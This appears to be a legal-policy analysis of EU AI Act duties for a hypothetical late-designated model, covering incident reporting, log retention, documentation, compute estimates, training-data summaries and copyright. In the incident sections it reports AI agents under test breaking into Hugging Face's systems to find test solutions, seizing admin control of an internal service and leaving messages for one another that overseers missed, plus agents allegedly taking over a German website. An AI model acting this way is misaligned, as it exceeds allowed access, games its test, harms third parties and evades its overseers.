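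For a closed model, the question of who made a modification mostly arises when customers fine-tune the model through the provider's interface. The Commission considers that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. That suggests Model M's provider would count as having made the modification, because it holds the weights throughout.

### Is it worth designating an open model late?

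A sceptic would say that the duties achieve little once the weights are public. The provider no longer controls the dangerous copies, and the people most likely to misuse them will ignore every warning, filter and new licence. Designation then burdens the one company that was open about its model but barely reduces the risk. It could also lead other developers to test less, to avoid finding anything that might get their models designated.

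One argument for designation is that most users have no criminal plans, and many will download a safer version or install a filter if the provider offers one. This reduces the risk from accidents and careless products. Testing also helps when the provider can't act on the results itself, because governments and defenders can use them to prepare for what the model makes possible. The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that much of this testing won't happen without a legal duty. The duties also apply to later versions of the model, which the provider can still change or withhold before release.

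How much designation achieves therefore depends on the threat. It offers little protection against a skilled group that already has the weights and wants to build a weapon, and the Commission shouldn't rely on it for that. For more ordinary misuse and for future versions, the remaining duties seem worthwhile. They would achieve more if the Commission acted before the provider published the weights, so it has reason to look first at closed models whose providers have announced plans to open them.

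## Can a provider track and report serious incidents it was not set up to record?

If criminals steal Model M's weights or use the model in an attack, its provider has to tell the AI Office. Article 55(1)(c) requires such reports "without undue delay" (quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The provider can report incidents that happen after designation, but whether it can report those from the ten months before depends on what records it happened to keep.

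### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines the term for AI systems (finished products), not for the models inside them. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reproduces, it is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
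- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's Guidelines apply this list to general-purpose AI models and add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. These include cyberattacks and the loss of the weights, through theft or the model copying itself out. The addition matters because a theft of weights may not harm anyone for months. But the Guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could argue that a breach counts only once it leads to one of the four outcomes on the list.

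The definition is vague in places, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised this. If someone dies after following Model M's wrong advice about a drug dose, the model may have led to the death indirectly, even if a pharmacist also missed the error. The item on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading a leak of one customer's details might count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, so model providers can apply it only by analogy.

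### The Code's deadlines

The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, defines "without undue delay" as a number of days, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
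| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The provider must report an incident once it thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm, even without proof. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the provider's response and the evidence that the model was involved. A root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, can follow. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

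Signatories keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. (A ten-year period, counted from release, applies to the Code's descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. For Model M it runs until March 2036.)

A provider that starts late can use the European Commission's reporting template instead of designing its own form. The Commission issued the template on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

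### Incidents after designation

Within days, Model M's provider can open a reporting address, appoint someone with authority to file reports, and tell its customers about both. Signatories to the Code are also expected to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The Code's suggested methods for monitoring the model itself include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and logging that protects users' privacy. None of this depends on what the company did in 2026, so for incidents after designation the duty is *met in full*.

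If the provider published the weights, it will hear of many incidents late or never. It can still report whatever it learns, since the Code asks only for information "to the best of their knowledge". For copies of the published weights, the tracking and reporting obligations are *met in part*.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Good monitoring doesn't guarantee that a company will recognise an incident quickly. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test.

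OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that the AI agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service, and took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, found evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and published its account the next day.

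Under the Code's five-day rule, a report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due by 25 July. But the incident discovered on 5 July was arguably a serious breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, in which case a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the main break-in began. It is hard to say whether that incident was serious enough to require a report. The same doubt arose in September over OpenAI's "RubyGems" incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission had received no formal incident report about it, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

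OpenAI also had a problem with internal communication. It concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages the agents were leaving for one another. Model M's provider should therefore decide in advance who judges whether an alert is a serious incident, and make sure engineers' findings reach that person. Otherwise the provider could dispute when the "company" became aware of an incident that several employees already knew about.

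Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the breach. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. However, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public.

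The official was in a better position to know than Benifei, who may not have heard about the private notice. Still, OpenAI connected its models to the breach only on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission can have had little more than a day's warning. The private notice also may not have been a formal incident report.

The AI Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In October, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information.

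### Incidents with models not yet released

Most of the activity in July came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading of this definition, the prototype was never a general-purpose AI model, so Article 55 didn't require OpenAI to report the prototype's activity.

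The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle closes part of this gap, because a company can already have duties for a model it is still training for release. But that argument is much weaker for a prototype that will never reach the market.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part in the break-in. The copies under test ran with reduced safeguards, but the Commission treats all of a provider's versions of a model as the same model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement made the incident reportable for OpenAI. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also conclude that this incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. An identical attack by the prototype alone could well have fallen outside the reporting duty.

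Whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment remains in dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of this question, and Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Excluding these models would be hard to defend as policy, since an escaped prototype can do as much damage as a released model.

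Model M's provider can't use this exclusion, because the model has been on the market since March 2026. An incident involving an internal test copy of Model M counts too. If the company trains research prototypes that it won't release, it would do well to voluntarily report serious incidents involving those.

### Which records reconstruct an incident

In the Code's recital on incident reporting, Samwald and colleagues warn that providers can't gather the relevant information only in retrospect. By the time a provider learns of an incident, the information may be lost, overwritten or spread across many places.

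To reconstruct misuse of Model M, investigators need the prompts and answers, any commands the model sent to outside tools, and the results of any safety filters. They also need to know which version and system prompt were in use. Account data, such as payment details, network addresses and login times, can connect conversations that would look harmless on their own.

In the Hugging Face case, the companies linked the attack to OpenAI by comparing such records. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging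 Face Incident in Plain English* reports that investigators eventually recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents.

Storage cost is a poor reason for not having such logs. If Model M's service handles 30,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the text takes up about 10 gigabytes a day, or roughly 3 terabytes over ten months. Contracts and privacy law impose more serious limits.

Article 55 sets no retention period for usage logs, so providers choose their own, which can differ between products and customers. Under some business contracts, the provider stores no prompts or answers. The Code's five-year retention rule covers incident documentation, not every conversation.

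The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much a provider may keep. Conversations with a chatbot often contain names, health problems or details about other people. A company needs a specific purpose for storing such data, may store only what that purpose requires, and must delete or anonymize it once it is no longer needed. Before designation, Model M's provider could justify some logging as protection against abuse, but it couldn't rely on Article 55. Since 15 January 2027 it has had a legal duty to track incidents, which strengthens the case for keeping more. It would still struggle to defend storing every conversation for years in case one turned out to matter.

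A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of all conversations for a short period and keep those flagged by a safety filter for longer. When the provider suspects an incident, it can preserve everything connected with it. Data protection law takes precedence over the Code here, since signatories may redact reports where EU law requires it and the five-year period is subject to the same law.

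A provider that keeps few logs will learn of few incidents, which could tempt some providers to keep as few logs as possible. Article 55 did not prevent Model M's provider from doing this in 2026. Now that the provider must "keep track of" incidents, it can't choose a retention period so short that it would never notice one.

### An October incident discovered in February

Suppose that on 12 October 2026 a criminal group uses Model M to break into a logistics company's network and steal its data. The provider notices nothing. On 8 February 2027, about three weeks after designation, a security firm sends the provider convincing evidence that the group used Model M.

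The provider could argue that it has nothing to report. It had no Article 55 duties for Model M in October, because they began only with the designation. Article 55(1)(c) also describes a sequence of tracking, documenting and reporting, which the provider wasn't obliged to begin in October. If the duty covered earlier incidents, it might extend to ones the provider had discovered and resolved in the summer of 2026. The Code's deadlines for those would have expired before the duty existed.

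However, Article 55(1)(c) covers "serious incidents" without limiting them to those that happen after classification. The Code counts its deadlines from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, not from when it happens, and by 8 February the provider has the duty. The Code also applies to incidents along the entire model lifecycle, and most of that lifecycle came before designation. Requiring a report in February doesn't penalise the provider for not reporting in October. The report would still be useful, because the group's method may still work on Model M. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission describes incident reporting as an early warning system, and that purpose makes sense here too.

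The case for reporting seems stronger. Counting from when the provider became aware of an incident also resolves the concern about how far back the duty goes. An incident that the provider knew about and resolved before 15 January needs no separate report, though it belongs in the risk assessment. If a known incident was unresolved on that date, the safest course is to report it within the Code's usual period, counted from designation.

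In September 2026 the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about events in May, when thousands of agents allegedly took control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). This is a partial precedent for reporting old incidents, but OpenAI presumably already had the Article 55 duties in May, so it doesn't settle what duties a provider has for the time before designation.

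The attack on the logistics company is a cybersecurity breach, so if it was serious, Model M's provider must send its initial report by 13 February. If it files on 12 February, updates are due by 12 March and 9 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June 2027. If the final report is dated that day, the provider must keep it until at least 29 June 2032.

It can meet all of these dates, but the content of the reports depends on the logs.

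| What the reports should contain | With logs from October | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | The group's first and last requests | An estimate from the victim's records |
| Harm and victims | The victim's account, plus other targets named in the logs | The victim's account |
| Chain of events | Each step the model took | The steps that left traces on the victim's network |
| Root cause | The prompts used and the safeguards that failed | A guess, based on tests of the October version |
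| Related patterns | Similar activity in other accounts | Only activity since the surviving logs begin |

Tests on stored weights can show that Model M was able to carry out the attack, but not what the group asked it to do. The provider should disclose such gaps, as the Code requires for information a provider doesn't yet have.

For incidents before designation, the duty to track and report is *met in full* if the relevant records survive. If they don't, it is *met in part*, because the provider can still report what others tell it, but its duty to track the incident is *no longer met*.

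A few days can decide which grade applies. If the provider deletes its logs after 90 days, the records of the 12 October attack disappeared on 10 January, five days before designation. Had the attack happened on 26 October, the records would have lasted until 24 January, and the provider could have saved them by suspending deletion as soon as the Commission's letter arrived. Suspending deletion for every customer might breach the GDPR, but the provider could more easily justify suspending it for accounts that its filters had already flagged.

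## Can missing training records and data summaries be reconstructed?

Article 53(1) requires the provider to write three documents that depend on training records: technical documentation for the authorities (point (a)), information for companies that build on the model (point (b)) and a public summary of the training content (point (d)). Model M's provider can still write all three in 2027. It can read some of the required information from the model itself and calculate some from invoices and logs. But if nobody recorded why the engineers made a choice, or where a text came from, the provider may have no way to find out.

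Late designation explains few of these gaps. The provider of the closed Model M has been required to have all three documents since March 2026, so they should have existed before the Commission's letter. Mätzler similarly interprets the AI Office's first requests as showing that it expects providers to have drafted their documentation already. The open version of Model M is a harder case because, of the three documents, its provider had to produce only the public summary until designation, and could delete its notes on the training run without breaching Article 53.

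### The two annexes, item by item

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum content of the technical documentation, including a second section that applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Annex XII* has the shorter list for downstream companies. The grades below are for a provider that has kept the weights, invoices, contracts and some of its code, but has no training data, no data-processing scripts and no notes.

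| Information | Annex XI | Annex XII | Where the provider can find it now | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | 1(d) | 1(f) | The model's files | *Met in full* |
| Types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | 1(e) | 1(g), 2(b) | The model's files | *Met in full* |
| Intended tasks and suitable AI systems | 1(a) | 1(a) | Product documents | *Met in full* |
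| Use policy, release date, distribution, licence | 1(b), 1(c), 1(f) | 1(b), 1(c), 1(h) | Published terms and launch records | *Met in full* |
| Tools, hardware and software for integration | 2(a) | 1(d), 1(e), 2(a) | The running service | *Met in full* |
| Compute and training time | 2(d) | – | Invoices and logs | *Met in full* |
| Energy use | 2(e) | – | An estimate from the compute | *Met in full* |
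| Training methods | 2(b) | – | Surviving code and settings | *Met in part* |
| Reasons for design choices | 2(b) | – | Notes, or failing that, memory | *No longer met* |
| Type, amount and origin of the data | 2(c) | 2(c) | Contracts, bills, crawler code | *Met in part* |
| How the provider selected, cleaned and checked the data | 2(c) | 2(c) | Processing scripts | *No longer met* |
| Evaluation methods and results | Section 2(1) | – | New tests | *Met in full* |
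| Adversarial testing, fine-tuning and other adaptations | Section 2(2) | – | New tests, records of later training | *Met in part* |
| How the software components fit together | Section 2(3) | – | The running service | *Met in full* |

Most items on the list are easy to reconstruct. A short program can count the parameters in a weights file within minutes, and the model's configuration file gives the number of layers and the longest input the model accepts.

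Annex XI requires providers to document key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and the reasons are harder to reconstruct than the choices themselves. The code may show that the engineers trained on 15 trillion tokens, but not why they stopped there. Old experiment results, code reviews and chat messages can supply some of the reasons, since they show which alternatives the team compared. For the rest, the provider has to interview the people involved, some of whom will have left. It should label anything based on these interviews as a reconstruction made in 2027, because people who now know that the Commission considers the model risky will be tempted to remember more careful reasons than they had.

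Reconstructing the data depends a lot on whether the processing scripts survive. Scripts change often, and a provider that has them may not know which version it used. If it also kept the raw data, it can run the most likely version on that data and check whether the output has the right number of tokens. A match is good evidence that it has found the right version.

Providers must also describe any measures they used to detect unsuitable data sources and any methods they used to detect bias, under Annex XI. A provider that used none can say so, which completes this part of the documentation even if it reflects badly on the provider. This part is incomplete only if the provider doesn't know whether it used any.

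The annex requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which may let some providers supply less. This flexibility is of little use to Model M's provider, because the Commission has just designated the model because of its risk.

Signatories of the Code can record much of this on a standard form, which is available on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, while Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the second section of Annex XI.

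With these gaps, Article 53(1)(a) as a whole is *met in part*. Article 53(1)(b) is also *met in part*, although only the training data item in Annex XII is at risk. Downstream companies mostly need to know what the model does and how to connect it, which the provider can find out at any time.

### Calculating Model M's compute

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. The architecture method uses the formula

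C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the operations that each parameter needs for each token: roughly two when the model predicts the next token, and four when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. For Model M, 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The provider can read the parameter count, P, from the weights file. The number of training tokens, D, isn't stored there, but the provider can recover it from the training settings by multiplying the number of steps by the tokens per step. For instance, one million steps of 15 million tokens each gives 15 trillion tokens. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so using their full parameter count would give far too high a result.

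The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the average share of that speed achieved during training (utilisation). Suppose the invoices for Model M show 4,000 chips running for 46 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, this gives about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the first estimate. A provider that can use both methods should do so, because agreement between them makes a serious error in either less likely.

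Utilisation is the least certain input because invoices don't record it. In its worked examples, the Commission takes chip-hours from published descriptions of two models and assumes 50% utilisation. With that figure, Model M's total rises to 7.9 × 10^24 operations. Chips can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations a second, and the Commission counts both equally, so a provider that no longer knows which format it used could be wrong by a factor of two.

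The estimate doesn't have to be exact. It must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30%, and the provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission set this margin for comparing models with its thresholds, but it would be odd to demand more precision for the same number in Annex XI. (Under Article 53(5), reproduced by Eduverse, the Commission may also prescribe methods for measuring compute and energy.)

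Energy use can be estimated from the chip-hours, about 4.4 million for Model M. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1 kilowatt, training used roughly 4.4 gigawatt-hours. Annex XI expressly allows an estimate based on computational resources when nobody measured the energy. It has no similar provision for missing information about data.

### When the error reaches 10^25 FLOP

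With a 30% margin, an estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 means a true value between 4.4 × 10^24 and 8.2 × 10^24, safely below the 10^25 threshold. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. Missing records can easily move Model M's estimate into that range.

Synthetic data is the most likely cause. If a provider trains on AI-generated text that isn't publicly accessible, it must count the computation used to generate that text, including any text it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation used to generate all 100.

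Suppose 1 trillion of Model M's 15 trillion tokens were private synthetic text from another model with 70 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. If nobody recorded how much text the company discarded, the total could be any of these:

| Share of generated text kept | Tokens generated | Compute for generation | Total for Model M | Range with a 30% margin |
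|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 2 trillion | 2.8 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24 |
| One in 10 | 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 |
| One in 30 | 30 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 |

The size of the model that generated the text matters as much. If it had 400 billion parameters and the provider kept one token in ten, generation alone would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that bought the text through another company's interface may not know the model's size and would have to guess it from the price.

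Missing records of discarded runs can have the opposite effect and make the compute estimate too high. The Commission doesn't count experiments that only informed the engineers, failed attempts at generating synthetic data, or tests of the finished model. If the provider has only the invoices for the whole project, it can't separate these from the training that counts. At 40% utilisation, 7 million invoiced chip-hours would give an estimate of about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, although the final run took only 4.4 million chip-hours.

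The Guidelines' annex on compute doesn't specify which end of an estimated range determines whether a model meets the threshold. Presumably the best estimate does, and a provider whose range includes the threshold would be wise to show the AI Office how it calculated the estimate. Model M is already subject to Article 55 because it has been designated, so its total compute now matters mostly for establishing the provider's past obligations. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the provider should have notified the Commission, and its duties began during training.

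### What the public summary must contain

The summary is for outsiders, such as authors and publishers who want to know whether a company used their work. It covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. The provider must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and some aspects of data processing.

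The public data summary requires less detail than Annex XI. For the amount of text, the provider only ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Model M's 15 trillion tokens belong in the top box even if the count is off by a quarter. For licensed data, the provider states whether it has licences and which kinds of content they cover, but does not have to name the licensors.

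Providers must give more detail about public datasets and crawled websites. They must name and link every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text. If Model M's public text datasets totalled 10 trillion tokens, its provider would have to name and link each one above 300 billion. Providers must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much of their content was used. For a crawl of 2 million domains, that is 200,000 domains. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

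The grades below assume the same provider as before, with invoices, contracts and some code but no training data.

| Part of the summary | Where the provider can find it now | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and release date | Company records | *Met in full* |
| Types of content and size ranges | Training settings, bills | *Met in full* |
| Languages and latest collection date | Staff, tests of the model | *Met in part* |
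| Large public datasets | Download scripts, staff | *Met in part* |
| Licensed and other private data | Contracts | *Met in full* |
| Crawlers, their behaviour and the collection period | Crawler code, server bills | *Met in part* |
| Top 10% of crawled domains | The data with its web addresses | *No longer met* |
| Use of customers' data | Product settings, privacy notices | *Met in full* |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Bills, code | *Met in full* |
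| Other sources, such as text written by contractors | Contracts, payments | *Met in full* |
| Removal of illegal content | Filter scripts | *No longer met* |

(The form also asks how the provider respected copyright opt-outs, which belongs with the copyright policy.)

A provider that still has the data can produce the domain list in a few days of computing if each text still carries its web address. If only the crawler's logs survive, the list will be approximate, because the logs don't show which pages were later filtered out. All of Article 53(1)(d) can usually be *met in full* if the provider has the data; otherwise the duty is *met in part*.

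The summary was due on the day of release. According to the European Commission, a provider that trains the model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a materially significant change. Model M's provider can do this for all training from 2027 onwards, regardless of which earlier records it lost.

### How complete such records are in practice

Outsiders can see only what companies publish. The broadest measure of what they publish is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

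The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new. Scores were among the lowest on several topics that a late provider would have to document. On average, companies disclosed 15% of the items on the properties of their data (such as size, languages and subjects), 26% on compute, and 31% on how they acquired the data. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about data properties. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used.

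Companies may have records they don't publish, so these numbers don't show that the records are missing. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, so it evidently knew how to measure them. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose information about their data. IBM met all 34 indicators on data, compute and other inputs, which suggests that thorough records are feasible, at least for a relatively small model.

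Training summaries were slow to appear. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for them in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, grades the five documents they found on 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and easy to understand. One person scored each document and a second checked the result.

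The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, but it may never have been meant as the official summary. The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. Bria AI scored well partly because it uses only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

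By August 2026, AIAL had assessed 39 summaries, but only one was from a Chinese company, MiniMax. A published summary may also contain little information. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that xAI ticked the largest size range for text, images, audio and video, and that these ranges often group very different models together.

Part of the early delay may have been tactical. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* considers it plausible that companies were waiting for someone else to publish first. If so, many could have filled in the form but chose not to.

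Auditing where the data came from is even harder, because an auditor needs the data or a reliable record of it. Wan and colleagues describe data provenance as poorly understood, and IBM was the only company to score on all five of their data-property indicators, including third-party access. A late provider also can't count on good documentation from the developers whose models it built on. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found descriptions for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face. It is unknown how many providers could answer every question in Annex XI if the AI Office asked.

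### What the weights reveal about the data

A provider without records could not recover most of the list of sources from the model itself, because the weights are much smaller than the training text. Model M's weights take up 140 gigabytes and its training text about 60 terabytes, more than 400 times as much. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only a small fraction of it.

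Models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. If Model M can continue a long and unusual text word for word, its training data almost certainly included that text. The same applies if it can reproduce a canary string from a benchmark's files.

Researchers can also test whether a particular document was in the training data by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to its wording than to that of similar documents. The signal is weak for text the model was trained on only once, as is the case for much of the web. A result can also have another explanation. For example, familiarity with well-known projects may have raised scores on the software-bug benchmark.

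Some general features of the training data are easier to estimate. Asking the model about dated events shows roughly when the data ends. The model's list of tokens gives a hint about which languages the data contains, because developers usually build the list from the most common letter sequences in a sample of text. These findings could support a cautious entry in the summary, marked as an estimate.

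None of this identifies the source. The same news article may appear on fifty websites, and the weights don't record which copy the crawler fetched. They also can't show that a text was absent from the training data, since a model may retain almost nothing of a text it was trained on. They don't show what the provider removed before training, or why, either. Tests on the model can therefore correct or support a summary, but they can't replace the domain list.

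### If the information is gone

The Commission's rule for missing information in training data summaries covers only models released before 2 August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. If their providers cannot supply some of the information despite their best efforts, because it is unavailable or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve, they must state and justify the gap in the summary.

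Providers of later models have a narrower allowance. The European Commission lets every provider limit answers to what is relevant, necessary and "practicable to obtain", but only in specified parts of the form. For a public dataset without a link, the provider may write "not known" for the collection dates. It needs to describe regional or demographic characteristics only if that information is readily available. The list of crawled domains has no such qualification.

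Model M's provider could ask the AI Office to apply the legacy rule by analogy. A strict deadline can't recover data that no longer exists, and an acknowledged gap is more useful to the public than a guess. But the legacy rule exists for companies that trained their models before they knew what they would have to disclose. The Commission published the summary form in July 2025, about eight months before Model M's release, and the summary was due whether or not the model posed a systemic risk. The provider could have saved a list of domains while it still had the data.

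The analogy fits a model released a few weeks after the form came out better, since its provider may have deleted the raw data long before. In its Guidelines, the European Commission told companies that were already training a model in August 2025 to contact the AI Office if they expected difficulties. A provider that did so has a much better argument than one that raises the problem only after designation.

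The only written allowance for gaps in any provider's technical documentation concerns energy. The provider of the open Model M deserves the most leniency here, because Article 53(2) had exempted it from writing this documentation. It should document what it can, list each missing item, explain when and why the record disappeared, and keep the evidence of its search. The Commission prescribes this procedure for legacy summaries, and it would be hard to justify asking more of a company that was exempt at the time.

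## Can copyright compliance be repaired once training is finished?

A provider that kept its training data can complete the public summary at any time. It may find from the same data that its crawler, the program that collects web pages, copied works whose owners had objected, and no later document can undo that copying. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Model M's provider can write such a policy in January 2027, but it had finished collecting the model's data by March 2026.

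Designation adds nothing to this duty, which has applied to Model M since release.

### The exception for text and data mining

To train a model, a provider first copies the training texts, and copyright normally lets an owner forbid copying. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for things like patterns and trends. The exception applies only if the person copying has lawful access to the work and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. Under Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, a provider must have a copyright policy that, in particular, identifies and complies with these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technology.

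Website owners often make the reservation in robots.txt, a small text file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a November 2026 opinion by Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the EU Court of Justice). According to this summary, he also accepts Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out for website owners, and thinks that even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. If he is right, crawlers will have to respect more kinds of reservation as they get better at understanding text.

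A crawler must respect any reservation of rights in place when it makes a copy. Suppose Model M's crawler copied a newspaper's website on 1 May 2025. If the newspaper had reserved its rights in March, the crawler should have skipped the site, and the exception did not cover the copy. If the newspaper reserved its rights only in September, the exception covered the copy in May, but the provider must skip the site from then on. It is less clear whether the provider may use its stored copy to train a new model in 2027, because training usually involves making further copies.

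The provider can often find out afterwards which of these happened by comparing the dates in its crawl logs with old versions of the newspaper's robots.txt file, which public web archives keep for many sites. It can then delete the newspaper's articles from its stored data to keep them out of the next model's training, but Model M has already been trained on them.

### Which parts of the Code work late

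The Code's Copyright chapter contains one commitment with five measures. Most concern the provider's procedures or the model's output, so the provider can adopt them at any time.

| What the Code requires | What a late provider can do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A written copyright policy, with people responsible for it | Write it and appoint them | *Met in full* |
| No bypassing of paywalls, no crawling of recognised piracy sites | Obey the rule in new crawls | *No longer met* for a past crawl that broke it |
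| Compliance with robots.txt and other machine-readable reservations | Obey the rule in new crawls | *No longer met* for a past crawl that ignored them |
| Public information about the provider's crawlers | Publish it and announce changes | *Met in full* |
| Safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright | Add filters or train the model further | *Met in full* on its own service, *met in part* for published weights |
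| A ban on infringing uses | Add it to the terms, or a warning to an open model's documentation | *Met in full* |
| A contact and a complaints procedure for rightsholders | Set them up | *Met in full* |

A simple output filter compares the model's answers with protected texts and blocks answers that contain long matches. A provider that deleted its training data doesn't have most of those texts. It can still block works that rightsholders send it, which is one reason to open the complaints contact early.

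These safeguards matter even if the training was lawful. Szpunar's opinion mainly concerns chatbots that fetch news articles from the web to answer questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he thinks such an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it reuses the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. In his view, the chatbot's provider is responsible if this reuse is part of its business model or it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Model M's customers can connect it to search tools, so its provider has reason to add such measures whatever happened in 2025.

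Complaints about past conduct are harder to resolve. A signatory must act on a well-founded complaint diligently and within a reasonable time. If a novelist complains that Model M's crawler ignored a reservation, the provider can block passages from the novel in the model's answers, delete the stored copy and skip the novelist's website in future, but it can't remove the novel from training that has already happened.

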